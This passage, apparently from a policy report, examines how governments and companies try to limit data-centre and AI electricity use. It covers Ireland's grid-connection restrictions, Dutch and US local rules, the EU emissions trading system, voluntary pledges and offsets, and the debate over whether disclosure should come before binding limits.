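Ireland's energy regulator told network operators in 2021 to weigh each data centre's application by its location and its ability to supply power or reduce its own use when the grid is short. In practice, that stopped new connections around Dublin. A revised policy from December 2025 allows new connections again if the data centres provide enough generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition, cover 80% of their annual use with additional Irish renewable power.

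The restriction did not stop growth. According to Irish statistics, data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because sites that already had connections kept increasing their use. Data centres typically use about half their connection capacity, so existing sites can have room to double their use even when new connections are frozen. The restriction may still have slowed growth, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from the national share.

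The Dutch rule restricts only data centres of more than 10 hectares and 70 MW, and it still allows them in two northern areas. A company could avoid it by building several smaller sites. In the United States, towns and counties have made most of the decisions about data centres. In August 2025, for example, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency, which limits their electricity use for a few hours but not their annual total.

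Local limits also tend to push construction elsewhere, since a company refused permission in Dublin may build in Frankfurt or Ohio. They work much better for local problems, such as an overloaded power line or a shortage of water.

The EU's emissions trading system does limit total emissions from the plants it covers. These include power stations and other fuel-burning plants with an input above 20 MW, including a data centre's own turbines if they are that large. The number of new allowances falls every year, by 4.3% of a fixed baseline from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028. If the older site in the example bought its extra 78 GWh from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kWh, the plants' owners would need allowances for about 31,000 more tonnes, leaving fewer for everyone else. In 2024, emissions covered by the system were roughly half their 2005 level, though subsidies for wind and solar power also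 helped.

Outside Europe, caps on carbon from power stations are patchy. The United States, where most new gas plants for data centres are planned, has no national cap.

### Voluntary pledges

France, other countries and 37 companies formed the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* (Diab, 2025) describes its aims as setting common standards for measuring and reporting energy use and sharing research on more efficient AI. Members did not commit to limiting their own energy use. At the same summit, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign even a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable AI".

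Net-zero targets are more ambitious because they cover total emissions. Luccioni and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had committed to net-zero emissions within 5 to 15 years. The companies plan to meet these targets mainly through clean-power contracts and carbon offsets, which are payments for cutting or absorbing emissions elsewhere. A company could meet its target while using ten times as much electricity as before.

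Offsets compensate for emissions only if the project they fund would not have happened without the money, which is hard to prove. Suppose a company still emits 10 million tonnes and buys offsets for all of it, but 3 million tonnes' worth pays to protect forests that nobody planned to cut down. The company reports zero net emissions, but the true figure is 3 million tonnes. Offsets also do nothing for people who live near the data centre or its power plant.

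So far, emissions at Google, Microsoft and Amazon have moved away from these targets, though some of the clean power capacity they have contracted has not been built yet. No outside authority can penalise the companies for missing or changing a target.

### First step or postponement

Supporters of disclosure and ratios say governments need data before they can set a sensible limit. Without site-level figures, a regulator could not divide a national cap fairly between an efficient data centre and a wasteful one. Reporting has already led to further rules. The EU began collecting data in 2024, used it to design a label in 2026 and plans to propose minimum standards in 2027. Linklaters expects banks and public buyers to use the label, so a poor grade could cost an operator money even without a legal minimum. The German register also gave campaigners and officials evidence that a third of sites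 can already meet the future limits.

Critics answer that capacity is growing faster than these rules are being introduced. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that EU capacity should rise from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW in 2030. If those figures count only the computers, and new standards cut the average PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 by then, electricity use would still rise by 87%. Any standard proposed in 2027 still has to pass through the European Parliament and the member states, so much of this capacity will exist before it applies. The German bill shows that governments can also loosen the required ratios after operators complain.

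Schön and colleagues argue that neither self-reporting nor more efficient algorithms are enough. They want independent checks on company figures and would require a life-cycle assessment before a model is released or infrastructure is greatly expanded. Regulators would weigh the social benefit against the environmental cost before construction. That could limit total impact if they refused enough projects, though they would have the same difficulty ranking uses as the advocates of compute budgets. Diab asks for less, mainly binding disclosure that covers suppliers and electronic waste, with incentives to meet energy benchmarks.

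Ireland's experience counts against the claims that limits on data centres require detailed disclosure first and that disclosure makes limits unnecessary. Its regulator restricted new data-centre connections in 2021, three years before the EU collected its first data-centre reports, using what the grid operator already knew about demand. Ireland later joined the EU's reporting scheme but kept conditions on new connections. The regulator acted because the grid was running short of power, a problem that voters and ministers would have noticed without any report on AI's carbon footprint.
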